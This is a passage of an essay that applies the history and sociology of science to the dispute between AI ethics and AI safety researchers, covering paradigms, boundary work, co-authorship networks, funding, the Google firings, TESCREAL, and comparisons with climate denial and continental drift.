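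| Ideas about method | Scores mean little without a theory of what the test measures | Case studies mean little for systems that don't exist yet |
| Religious or similar convictions | AGI is an ideology of the powerful | A technological turning point is coming |
| Professional standing | Results from company researchers carry little weight | Critics without a technical reputation get little attention |
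| Specialisation | Engineers seem naive about society | Social scientists seem naive about engineering |
| Societies, schools and seniority | Conference reviewers share many assumptions | Forum readers, fellowships and funders share many assumptions |

The list is perhaps too easy to apply. Almost everyone who rejects a claim has a theory, a preferred method and a profession, so an opponent can nearly always blame the rejection on one of them. A better test is a case where resistance should have been strong.

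Mathematics in 2026 was such a case. AI companies announced results that threatened the value of skills mathematicians had spent decades acquiring. In *The Determinants of Scientific Behaviour*, Martin (1978) argues that vested interests in expertise deserve more attention as a reason scientists reject unorthodox ideas, and few people have more invested in their expertise than Fields medallists. Yet Litt conceded his bet more than three years early, and 25 medallists began their declaration by accepting that language models could solve major open problems. Strong evidence overcame these interests within months on the narrow question of what AI could do in mathematics.

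### When is it right to set an anomaly aside?

The historian Thomas Kuhn gave a more sympathetic account in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that researchers in a mature science share a paradigm, a body of theory and model solutions from which they learn what problems to work on and what a good answer looks like. Most spend their careers extending the paradigm to new cases. When they get a result that doesn't fit, which Kuhn called an anomaly, they usually suspect the instrument or their own calculations before they suspect the theory.

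Scientists who keep a theory despite contrary evidence are often right. For about sixty years, Newton's theory seemed to predict only half the observed motion of the Moon's perigee, the point in its orbit closest to the Earth. Some people proposed changing the law of gravity, but around 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the mistake was in the mathematics. In the 19th century, astronomers found a small discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury, and some hoped that an undiscovered planet would explain it. This time Newton's theory was at fault, and Einstein explained the orbit in 1915 with a new theory. At the start, the two cases would have been very hard to tell apart.

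Kuhn also thought that scientists give up a paradigm only when they have another to replace it. In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna, noticed that far more women died after giving birth in one of his hospital's two maternity clinics than in the other. *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* recounts that the medical theories of the time could not explain the difference. Semmelweis had doctors wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and deaths fell sharply. But germ theory did not exist yet, so he couldn't convincingly explain why handwashing worked, and many doctors did not believe him.

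AI ethics researchers who see language models as imitators of text can set the proof of the Riemann hypothesis aside as a special case, because a computer can check a proof. Much of early AI safety theory was about agents that ruthlessly pursue a fixed goal, and it did not fit well with chatbots that usually understand what people mean by a vague request. Safety researchers could set this aside too, by arguing that the good behaviour may not last in more capable systems. Either response could turn out to be right, as when astronomers trusted Newton's theory to explain the Moon's orbit, or wrong, as when they trusted it to explain Mercury's.

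Kuhn expected a crisis when anomalies pile up in the areas a field cares about most. Someone who studies welfare software may care little about prime numbers, so even an AI's spectacular proof about them won't cause a crisis for her. If an AI system decided benefits appeals accurately and fairly for two years, she would find that evidence much harder to dismiss.

Neither community has a paradigm in Kuhn's full sense, which limits the comparison. He developed the idea after spending a year among social scientists, who disagreed about basic problems and methods far more openly than the natural scientists he knew. Researchers within each field, AI ethics and AI safety, disagree with one another much as those social scientists did.

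### Do opponents have to die first?

Max Planck, the physicist who began quantum theory, was more pessimistic about persuading scientists. He wrote that a new scientific truth becomes accepted because "its opponents eventually die, and a new generation grows up" familiar with it. People often shorten this to "science advances one funeral at a time".

David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested the idea in 1978 by studying how scientists received Darwin's theory. According to Hektoen International, a medical humanities journal, their study tracked the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869. Those who rejected evolution were about ten years older on average, but age explained only a small part of the difference in opinion. The journal's claim that age had no influence is therefore a little too strong.

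These two findings are compatible. Suppose half of a group accepts a theory and half rejects it, with average ages of 40 and 50 respectively and a standard deviation of 15 years within each half. Age then accounts for only 10% of the variation in opinion, and the group contains many elderly converts and young opponents. Hektoen International also mentions a study of plate tectonics in which older geologists accepted the theory sooner than younger ones.

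In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. These scientists had worked in 3,076 narrow research areas, which Azoulay and colleagues compared with 31,142 similar areas whose leading scientists had not died.

After a star's death, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the area, relative to the comparison group, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Research grants fell by about 23% for collaborators and rose by about 12% for others. Much of the new work came from scientists who had previously worked in other fields. They drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

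Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their power over funding or journals to keep outsiders out. Outsiders instead seemed reluctant to challenge a leading figure. The study also found some evidence that, even after a star's death, fewer outsiders entered the field if it was close-knit or the star's allies controlled grants and journals.

Both AI communities have famous members whom a newcomer might hesitate to contradict. AI safety also grew up as a close-knit field that depended heavily on one funder, and newcomers might find it hardest to bring different ideas into a field like that. But Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields organised differently from the life sciences, and a young field full of preprints and forum posts is organised very differently.

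AI is a poor fit for Planck's remark that new scientific truths win out because their opponents eventually die. Hinton was 75 when he publicly joined the AI safety cause. The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts by years in both directions within about twelve months. If some researchers never change their minds about AGI, age is unlikely to be the main reason.

### Who counts as scientific?

Researchers can also keep an idea out by describing science in a way that excludes it. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, calls this boundary work. Scientists contrast their work with something supposedly less scientific, which helps them gain authority, money and independence.

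Gieryn's main example is John Tyndall, a physicist who gave public lectures in Victorian London and wanted more support for research. His rivals were the Church and engineers. When he argued against the Church, he said that science was useful and relied on observed facts. He even encouraged a proposal for the nation to pray for the patients of one hospital so that someone could compare death rates before and after. When he argued against engineers, who had built steam engines and telegraphs without much help from universities, he said that science looked beyond mere facts to hidden causes and needed no practical use to justify it. Gieryn doesn't accuse him of lying, because science is both practical and theoretical, and Tyndall emphasised whichever side gave him an advantage.

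AI ethics researchers can do the same. When they argue with AI safety researchers, they can present themselves as the empirical side, which studies real victims instead of speculating. When they argue with a company that has just set a benchmark record, they can take the theoretical side and ask what the score means. AI safety researchers can emphasise their measurements and technical skill when they argue with AI ethics researchers, then defend abstract reasoning about future systems when a machine-learning engineer asks for an experiment. This isn't dishonest, but it makes each community harder to characterise than it appears in a single debate.

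Labels can also mark the boundaries of a field. A critic who calls a claim about AI "hype" or "science fiction" assigns it to advertising or literature, and can then feel excused from giving a technical answer. Some people on the safety side say that stopping a chatbot from writing offensive jokes is not real safety. A few, including Mowshowitz, have used the name "AI notkilleveryoneism" to keep their concern separate from such work.

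The labels may still be accurate, since companies do exaggerate and an offensive joke is not a catastrophe. Readers can check whether the person using a label also says which claim is wrong and why. Raji and colleagues did this when they called some products broken and documented how those products had failed.

Boundary work reveals little about who is right, as a quarrel in early 19th-century Edinburgh shows. Phrenologists there claimed to read people's characters from the bumps on their skulls. Anatomists and other critics accused them of having a quasi-religious mission, appealing to the public over the heads of experts, and holding theories too vague to refute. George Combe, the leading phrenologist, compared himself to Galileo and replied that the experts had already shown their contempt and could not judge him fairly. When the philosopher William Hamilton measured a part of the brain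 and found the opposite of what Combe's theory implied, Combe answered that phrenology was only an "estimative" science.

Critics of AI safety have made accusations very similar to those made against phrenology in the Edinburgh debates. The accusations fit phrenology, which was wrong about skulls, but opponents could have made most of them against a correct theory in its early years. Scientists also kept part of phrenology, including the general idea that different areas of the brain do different things. In *Cultural Boundaries of Science* (1998), which covers cases from phrenology to cold fusion, Gieryn finds no stable criteria that absolutely separate science from everything else. Critics therefore have to show that a forecast of AGI is wrong or badly supported, not just that it is "unscientific".

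### The subject researchers avoided

Machine-learning researchers treated AGI as outside serious science long before ChatGPT. AI researchers had promised too much in the 1960s and again in the 1980s, and each time their funders eventually lost patience. Many who stayed in the field during these "AI winters" called their work machine learning, pattern recognition or another modest name, partly to avoid looking like dreamers. Legg recalls that anyone who talked about AGI in the early 2000s was considered part of the lunatic fringe.

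Nobody had to enforce this taboo, because a researcher who brought up AGI over lunch could look unserious, and one who added that it might be dangerous could seem to be attacking her colleagues' work. *Scientific novelty beyond the experiment* quotes the botanist Edgar Anderson, who observed that a scientist one jump ahead of the others usually becomes their leader, while one who is two jumps ahead seems eccentric.

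Silence of this kind can make an opinion look much rarer than it is. Suppose that 30 of a laboratory's 100 researchers take AGI seriously, but each will say so only after five colleagues have. Nobody speaks, and a visitor concludes that nobody there believes in AGI. If five respected people then speak up for some outside reason, the other 25 can follow within days, without any new evidence. Something like this may have happened in 2023, when Hinton and Bengio went public. If so, part of the apparent sudden change in expert opinion came from experts voicing views they already held.

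The taboo was reasonable when it began, because decades of forecasts had failed and no program came close to general ability. It became harder to defend after 2020, as language models improved quickly. By then, some of the people who knew most about the technology had little practice in discussing where it might lead, and others had taken up the subject. Many AI ethics researchers trained in machine learning, so they may have learned the same caution from that training, independently of any views about present harms.

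Companies founded to build AGI may now have the reverse taboo. An employee who thinks AGI is fifty years away could find that as awkward to say over lunch as it once was to say that AGI was near.

### Audits, trends and thought experiments

Disciplines differ in what they count as good evidence, even when nobody is trying to exclude anyone. In *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina compared particle physicists with molecular biologists. The physicists worked in huge collaborations and spent much of their time studying the errors of their own detectors. The biologists worked in small laboratories and handled their materials directly, and when an experiment failed, they often changed the procedure and tried again without first finding out what had gone wrong. Both approaches produced reliable knowledge, but the physicists would have objected if a student had worked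 the way the biologists did.

AI ethics researchers often rely on case studies and audits. The 2018 audit *Gender Shades*, by Buolamwini and Gebru, tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The worst program misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. An average score would have hidden this difference. The audit was excellent evidence about the products of the time, but the companies improved them afterward, so anyone who used it to predict how well such programs would work five years later would have been too pessimistic.

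AI safety researchers rely more on trends and thought experiments, from which they can learn something about systems that don't exist yet. A trend in time horizons might give a government reason to prepare for much more capable agents, but it won't show that this year's agent wrongly rejects one group of tenants. Researchers in each community can therefore look at the other's best evidence and honestly conclude that it doesn't answer their own question.

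The contrast is imperfect. Bender and Koller's octopus is a thought experiment, and METR carefully measures existing systems. Methods also don't determine conclusions, since Fithian used METR's data to criticise its time-horizon estimates.

The AI safety activities that Ahmed and colleagues studied show how a community's habits could protect its beliefs. Career advice can attract people who already accept that advanced AI is dangerous, and forum readers can reward posts that agree. The new members may then write the next forecasts and papers. Peer review in AI ethics could have a similar effect if FAccT reviewers regard AGI forecasts as a distraction.

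But the same habits can bring in criticism. In 2023 Open Philanthropy held an essay competition for arguments that might change its views on AI. An essay that won one of the top prizes argued that low interest rates showed financial markets did not expect transformative AI soon. If people expected enormous wealth or extinction within a few years, they would have less reason to save, and interest rates should rise. A community that pays for such objections is not closed to them, though it might still give them too little weight.

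### Would a mistaken community behave differently?

In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), the sociologist David Bloor proposed a symmetry principle, which holds that sociologists should explain correct and mistaken beliefs by the same kinds of cause. He rejected the double standard by which people tend to explain correct beliefs by evidence and mistaken ones by psychology or politics. For example, they might say that Galileo believed that the Earth moves because he looked through a telescope, while his opponents were defending the Church.

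Someone who attributes Bender's doubts to her training in linguistics should also consider how Yudkowsky's years on a mailing list for enthusiasts of superhuman AI affected his fears. Both explanations may be true, but neither shows whether the belief it explains is correct.

Some critics think Bloor's principle leaves too little room for evidence. Litt changed his mind because AI solved problems he had expected it to fail at, and an explanation that omits this is a poor one. But we can keep the principle and count evidence among the causes of belief on both sides. Bender has evidence too, such as the way people confided in ELIZA.

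If communities resist new claims both when they are right and when they are wrong, their resistance is weak evidence about who is right. Both Galileo, who was right, and Combe, who was wrong about phrenology, met resistance. Suppose that 5% of radical new claims are correct, and that communities fiercely resist 80% of the correct ones and 90% of the wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, a fiercely resisted claim has about a 4.5% chance of being correct, slightly less than the original 5%.

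Resistance is also often useful. *Scientific novelty beyond the experiment* accepts that conservative peer review can prevent errors, though it can also delay legitimate progress. The physicists who rejected Weber's gravitational wave signals were right. If the signals had been real, historians might now cite those physicists as a standard example of closed-mindedness.

The word "resistance" is a problem here because it implies that the evidence should have persuaded a reasonable person, and the two communities disagree about whether the evidence for AGI is that good. *Science Historian I.B. Cohen Reviews Social Studies of Science* (Garfield, 1992) includes a review that mentions Barber's anger at scientists who made sweeping psychological and sociological claims about science without noticing the limits of their own impressions. AI researchers who diagnose their opponents from a few online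 arguments are doing much the same.

Researchers can test for bias without first deciding who is right. In 1977 the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent 75 journal reviewers versions of a paper that described identical methods but reported different results. Reviewers rated the same methods as worse when the results contradicted their own theoretical views.

The experiment suggested earlier, in which researchers from both AI communities rate the fairness of a test, could use this design by showing some of them a high score and others a low one. If ethics researchers found more faults when the score was high, and safety researchers found more when it was low, both communities would be resisting evidence. If only one group's ratings changed, the charge of resisting evidence would apply more to that group, though it could still be right about AGI.

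## What do careers, money and politics add?

AI ethics and AI safety researchers tend to have different employers, funders and political allies, as well as different habits of thought. These differences help explain why the two communities seldom work together and distrust each other's evidence. They explain less of the disagreement over how capable AI will become, because it predates most of the funding and grievances.

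### How far apart are they?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used co-authorship to measure the separation between the two fields. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". A language model then removed papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442.

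Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by the share of its matched keywords that were safety keywords. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword would score 0.75 and count as mixed. A paper counted as "pure" safety only if it scored 1, and as "pure" ethics only if it scored 0. About 90% of the papers were pure, split almost evenly between the two. They classified each author the same way, using all of that author's papers.

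Next they calculated homophily, the tendency to work with similar people, as the share of co-authorship links that join two people from the same community. It was 83.1%, compared with about 51% if the same people had chosen co-authors at random. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. Both are lower than the overall figure because each link between the two communities counts against both of them, but only once in the total.

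These three percentages are exactly consistent if Roytburg and Miller counted only two groups and either left out mixed authors or assigned each one to a side. Either choice would be a large omission or simplification, since 51% of authors with at least two papers were mixed.

The study's best-known finding, from its abstract, is that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the communities. The detailed results are about authors instead. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between the two communities. When Roytburg and Miller kept the network but shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a general feature of co-authorship, where a few prolific people connect everybody else.

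The distances between people are also less dramatic than the abstract implies. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher are connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are, so by this measure ethics researchers are further from each other than from safety researchers.

A keyword identifies a paper's topic but not what the researcher expects AI to become. Someone who studies how users trick chatbots into breaking their rules may think that AGI is centuries away. Co-authorship data can show that two groups rarely work together, but not why. Heart surgeons and psychiatrists seldom write papers together, but that doesn't mean they dismiss each other's views.

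### Who leaves the university?

One proposed cause of the disagreement is that people who expect rapid progress have disproportionately left universities for industry, partly because their work needs so much computing power. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI's future at Cambridge, suggests this in *The left is missing out on AI*, a 2026 essay by Dan Kagan-Kans in Transformer.

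Departures like these could make two groups disagree more without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that half of 100 academics expect AGI soon, and that companies hire 30 of those 50 but only 10 of the other 50. People who expect AGI soon then make up 75% of those who left and 33% of those who stayed. Students will hear mostly doubts about AGI from their professors, while interns will hear mostly confidence at the companies.

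There is good evidence that researchers leave academia for industry. Young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions are the most likely to go, according to *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*. Schneier, in *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, cites a model based on nearly seven million papers. In it, researchers who were about five years into their careers and among the most cited were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans whose work got average attention. Companies also have most of the equipment. They produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

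None of these sources recorded what the departing researchers believed, and surveys of experts' beliefs give the theory little support. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 339 experts from industry, universities and policy for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP. Its *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the beliefs of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. In Field's survey, industry respondents were slightly less confident than academics that existing methods could produce AGI.

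The theory may still be right about a handful of companies. LEAP's median expert expected much less progress than the leaders of frontier AI companies did. An industry-wide survey also includes many people who work on fraud detection or online shopping. The flow of people can also reverse. The number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and the new PhDs took jobs in academia, according to notes on the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*.

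Kagan-Kans also blames slow peer review. Mowshowitz told him that academics can't both follow their own norms and take part in the conversation, because their work is out of date by the time they publish it. Roytburg and Miller's study is a mild example. It came out as a preprint in December 2025 and in conference proceedings the following July. If AI's time horizons double every three and a half months, they quadruple in those seven months.

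Slow publication leaves the printed record out of date, which could mislead a journalist or civil servant who relies on it. It is a weaker explanation of what the researchers themselves think, because academics can post preprints, as Roytburg and Miller did, and can try the newest model on the day it comes out. Bender's main objections also don't depend on which model is the latest.

### Two sets of funders

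AI safety and AI ethics research mostly have different philanthropic funders, and the safety funders now have much more to spend. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists other donors too, and its estimates for 2026 total roughly $1.8 billion, although many are guesses and some money may be counted twice.

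The largest comparable effort on the other side is Humanity AI. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford, Mellon and Mozilla, promised it $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Its priorities are democracy, education, culture, work and security. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists grants of $500,000 each to Gebru's institute, the AI Now Institute and several others. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, to a new organisation called Resolution, was $160 million, or 320 times the size of each of those grants.

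These figures leave out the university salaries and government grants that support many ethics researchers, as well as the money the ten foundations give outside the shared fund. Even so, ethics researchers who feel that safety research is better funded are probably right.

In *Closing the Gap*, Leclerc argues that having different funders keeps the two fields disagreeing even if everyone is sincere. An ethics researcher who says that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is also making a case for her next grant. A safety researcher who calls ethics work too vague for engineers to use is doing the same for different donors. Funders can choose people whose arguments already appeal to them, so they don't have to ask anyone to exaggerate.

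Leclerc imagines a researcher who wants to use interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, to find out how the model encodes racial bias. Safety funders might find the proposal too political, and ethics funders might find it too technical. This is plausible, but Leclerc has no figures on how often funders reject such proposals. The essay also overstates the network study by saying that the two communities lose all connection without the top 1% of bridging authors. When Roytburg and Miller removed 100 of the best-connected authors, others still connected the two communities.

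Timing is a bigger problem for the idea that money caused the split. Researchers had already published nearly all the papers in Roytburg and Miller's network when Humanity AI began. On the safety side, Yudkowsky and Bostrom were discussing superhuman AI on a mailing list about two decades before Open Philanthropy made the subject a priority. Donors seem to have enlarged communities that already existed.

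Beliefs about AI timelines also attract money. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking gives shorter timelines as one reason for spending faster, but adds that most of the work would be worth doing even if AI took longer. This could become circular, because the same funder supports organisations that measure AI progress. The funder's staff recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. If Epoch AI's results shorten the funder's timelines, the funder has more reason to support such work. So far, Epoch AI has been willing to publish results that suggest longer timelines, such as its finding that no leading model met the standard it sets for its own staff.

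### What the firings did to trust

Google dismissed Gebru in December 2020 and Margaret Mitchell in February 2021. The two had led the ethical AI team together, and Mitchell had co-written the "stochastic parrots" paper under the pseudonym Shmargaret Shmitchell. After Gebru left, Mitchell searched her own work messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said Mitchell had broken its rules by moving confidential files outside the company. It also maintained that Gebru had resigned, which Gebru denied.

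Many AI ethics researchers concluded that a company would get rid of its own experts if they criticised an important product. That is a sensible reason to discount what companies publish. Suppose a company runs ten studies of its models, five flattering and five not, and publishes all the flattering ones but only one of the others. Even if every published study is accurate, a reader will see five good results out of six when the true figure is five out of ten.

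The distrust can then extend to people who had nothing to do with the dismissals. Many AI safety researchers work for AI companies or take money from people who became rich in technology. Leclerc describes critics, including Gebru, who think safety tests mainly let a company announce that it has passed while present harms continue. Ó hÉigeartaigh works at a university, but says people regularly call him a useful idiot for Big Tech.

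The dismissals can't have started the doubts about language models, because Bender and Koller published their octopus story months earlier. The dismissals more likely affected whose evidence ethics researchers would accept afterwards. Nobody has measured this, but the experiment suggested earlier, with tests credited to a company or a university, could do so by comparing researchers who joined the field before 2020 with those who joined later.

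### TESCREAL

Gebru and Torres distrust the wider movement behind AGI as well as the companies. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, extropians, singularitarians and cosmists look forward to technology that will remake human beings or spread intelligence through space. Rationalists try to reason better, and longtermists, who include many effective altruists, give great weight to people who may live in the distant future.

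In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres trace this family back to eugenics, the movement to "improve" the human population through selective breeding. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that the same ideas now motivate both the people racing to build AGI and many of the people warning about it. In their view, both groups imagine a utopia for a superior kind of being and neglect the people AI harms today. They want engineers to build systems with a defined purpose, which others can test, instead of a machine that is supposed to do everything.

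They are right that the movements share people and history, including the Extropians' mailing list. But the movements do not share a programme, and some of the people the acronym covers now want governments to shut down what others are building.

The usual reply is that the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, and Ronald Fisher, another eugenicist, developed much of the theory of randomised experiments. AI ethics researchers rely on modern statistics when they audit software for racial bias, and the field's links to eugenics don't make their results wrong. Likewise, whether a forecast that AI will outperform scientists by 2030 is true doesn't depend on what influenced the person who made it.

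Where a belief comes from matters when the main evidence for it is somebody's confidence. A person who has longed for superhuman machines since age 16 might expect them soon whatever the evidence, so other people can learn very little from that expectation. This is a good reason to rely on results that outsiders can check. The concern applies less to Hinton and Bengio, who built neural networks for decades before publicly warning about them.

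The TESCREAL critique is stronger as an argument about priorities, because a funder's philosophy is directly relevant to whom it chooses to help. A funder that cares mainly about trillions of possible future people may neglect a tenant whom a screening program has just rejected.

### Who is in denial?

In 2026 the dispute spread to political newsletters and magazines, where several writers accused the left of denying what AI could do. Left-wing authors had made similar complaints before. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI, capitalism, and the x-risk*, about an article in a socialist magazine, says most of the left wasn't engaging seriously with AI.

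Kagan-Kans quotes The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1, which describe language models as machines that merely predict or rearrange words. He traces this view to Bender, and thinks people who borrow it mistake a philosophical position about meaning for a measurement of what AI can do. He compares it to the old argument against global warming that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere, too little to matter. That argument ignores how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation, just as "it only predicts the next word" ignores what a system needs in order to predict words well.

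Rutger Bregman, a Dutch historian, develops the comparison furthest in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*. He recalls how climate deniers first said that the planet wasn't warming, then that people weren't responsible, then that it wouldn't be so bad, and finally that nobody could afford to fix it. He thinks AI sceptics have retreated in the same way, saying first that AI was a parrot, then that it could imitate but never reason, then that no serious business used it, and then that it was a financial bubble. He writes that "the deniers are us", counting himself among the liberals he is criticising.

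In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, Mounk compares AI's sceptics to people in early 19th-century Manchester who failed to notice the Industrial Revolution. He doesn't mention climate change. He identifies three kinds of denialism: that AI is incompetent, that it is only a stochastic parrot, and that it won't affect the economy much. The third is an odd thing to call denial, because Mounk himself explains that hospitals have hardly changed because regulation and professional interests slow them down, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor argue.

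The technology journalist Brian Merchant replied to Kagan-Kans in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He points to polls in which Americans are more worried than enthusiastic about AI, successful campaigns against data centres, and the wide support for actors and screenwriters when they went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. He suspects people who accuse the left of ignorance want to change the subject. In a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, he said he wouldn't call AI useless and accepted that it can write code.

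Merchant makes a good case that the left is politically active on AI. But this doesn't answer Kagan-Kans's complaint about what left-wing magazines say AI can do, because a popular campaign can still rest on a mistaken forecast.

Catherine Bracy runs TechEquity, which leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups in California. In *The Critics are Right*, she calls Merchant's reply persuasive but mostly sides with his opponents. She thinks that dismissing AI makes it harder to win support for controlling it, and that it doesn't matter politically whether AGI is close, because AI is already changing society. She also complains that AI safety groups have more money than hers and direct their harshest criticism at people like her.

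The blogger Freddie deBoer defended ignoring the excitement on different grounds, arguing that an enormous change won't need anyone to draw attention to it. The New York Times' *The left need sharper AI politics* accepts the point but answers that the change might come suddenly rather than gradually, so people should think about it beforehand.

### Is it like climate denial?

The resemblance is partly real. In both debates, people have used a true statement about a mechanism to dismiss its effects, and have switched to a new objection when the old one failed. Group loyalty also plays a part. When Ethan Mollick, a business professor whose writing about AI is moderate, said he would post less about it on the social network Bluesky because the subject was so fraught there, a left-wing journalist proposed chasing him off the earth as well.

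But Bregman's list of retreats combines claims by many people. If a linguist said in 2021 that models don't understand language and an economist said in 2026 that data centres are overpriced, neither of them has retreated from an earlier claim. To show a retreat, one would have to find the same person making each claim in turn.

The climate and AI debates differ most in how much the experts agree. At least 97% of publishing climate scientists accept that people are warming the planet. The physics behind this dates to around 1860, when John Tyndall showed that carbon dioxide absorbs heat. Nobody has a comparable theory for calculating when AI will match the best scientists. In LEAP, disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of surveyed experts gave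 AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%.

The sceptical quarter was far too cautious, since an AI-assisted solution came less than a year after LEAP's first results. But they were experts making an honest forecast, and people who shared their doubts in 2025 were not defying a scientific consensus. It is fair to accuse someone of "denial" if they still insist that AI cannot solve hard mathematical problems, because it has, but not if they doubt that AI will run a hospital by 2030.

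Commercial interests also work in opposite directions in the climate and AI debates. Fossil-fuel companies paid for campaigns that cast doubt on climate science, although Exxon's own scientists had predicted global warming quite accurately since the late 1970s. AI companies gain investors when people believe their technology will transform the world. People who distrust the richest party in each debate will therefore lean towards the scientists on climate and the sceptics on AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that newcomers find it hard to believe executives who say their product might destroy the world but keep building it. Matt Bruenig, a left-wing policy analyst who doesn't regard AI as autocomplete, told Kagan-Kans that the industry had lost credibility by spending the previous decade promoting cryptocurrencies.

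Scepticism about AI's power can also serve commercial interests, because an AI company that wants to avoid regulation may prefer lawmakers to see its product as an ordinary tool.

Bregman answers the suspicion that these forecasts are salesmanship by saying that independent academics, with no shares in AI companies, have also brought their forecasts forward. That is a good reply where the academics have their own evidence. For example, mathematicians who checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis did not have to trust Anthropic. But the sharpest recent revisions depend heavily on how much AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic, and outsiders can't yet check most of the evidence for that.

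## How did earlier disputes of this kind end?

Some scientific disputes about what is possible ended mostly because people found new evidence that sceptics could check. That is how geologists came to agree that continents move, and how scientists came to agree that splitting uranium atoms can produce electricity. Other disputes ended while their main question was still open. AI researchers largely gave up on neural networks around 1970 for reasons that turned out to be weak, and most scientists lost interest in the boldest form of nanotechnology without finding out whether it could work.

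### Ways to end a controversy

Historians and philosophers call the end of a scientific controversy closure. More than thirty scholars studied it in an American project between 1978 and 1982, and Tristram Engelhardt and Arthur Caplan edited the resulting book, *Scientific Controversies* (1987). In one chapter, *Ethical theory and the problem of closure*, the philosopher Tom Beauchamp points out that the word covers both disputes that people have finally resolved and disputes that ended without reaching the truth.

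Beauchamp's five types of closure, as Vallverdú (2005), in *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?*, describes them, are:

- **Sound argument:** somebody produces evidence or reasoning that answers the question.
- **Consensus:** the participants agree that the results are good enough, although no single argument is decisive.
- **Procedure:** a court, agency or panel follows rules it set in advance and announces a result.
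- **Negotiation:** the parties make a deal that suits them.
- **Natural death:** people lose interest or move on to another problem.

People can also disagree about how a controversy ended. Franklin thinks good arguments ended the dispute over Weber's gravitational waves, while Collins gives more weight to pressure among physicists. Martin and Evelleen Richards describe a similar disagreement about whether large doses of vitamin C help cancer patients, as the chemist Linus Pauling claimed. The usual account is that two trials at the Mayo Clinic, in 1979 and 1985, showed that the doses don't help. The rival account is that the Mayo researchers ignored how Pauling's side thought the treatment worked, and that the medical establishment then ended the argument by denying him a platform.

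A question can also be closed in one country and open in another. In 1969 the United States banned the artificial sweetener cyclamate after an experiment on a mixture of cyclamate and saccharin. Sweden and Finland prepared to follow within 72 hours without running their own tests, a kind of copying that Vallverdú calls "mimetic" closure. Spain went on allowing cyclamate. *How history and politics affect closure in biomedical discussions* (1987), which applies Beauchamp's types to the Soviet Union, argues that culture and politics make it hard to design one method of closure that works equally well everywhere.

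### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass, Pangaea, and had since drifted apart. He noted that the coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and that similar fossils and rock formations occur on both sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists already had other explanations. They thought animals had crossed between continents on land bridges that later sank (Pellegrini, 2019, *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*). They also thought mountains had formed as the Earth cooled and shrank, like the wrinkles on a baked apple.

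*The Rejection of Continental Drift* (Oreskes, 1999) reports that American earth scientists were especially hostile to continental drift and even called it "unscientific". Oreskes disagrees with the common explanations that Wegener couldn't say what force moved the continents, or that the time was not ripe. In *Plate tectonics* (2011), she argues that geologists badly needed a new theory by the 1920s. They had learned that radioactivity heats the Earth's interior, which undermined the idea of a shrinking planet. They also believed that continents float on denser rock, which made it hard to explain how a land bridge could sink.

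Oreskes thinks Americans and Europeans had different standards for good geology. According to Pellegrini, she found that Americans started from the physical evidence they observed, while Europeans were more willing to reason from the laws of physics and chemistry. NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* adds that few North American geologists studied the Southern Hemisphere, so they weren't asking the questions that continental drift answered.

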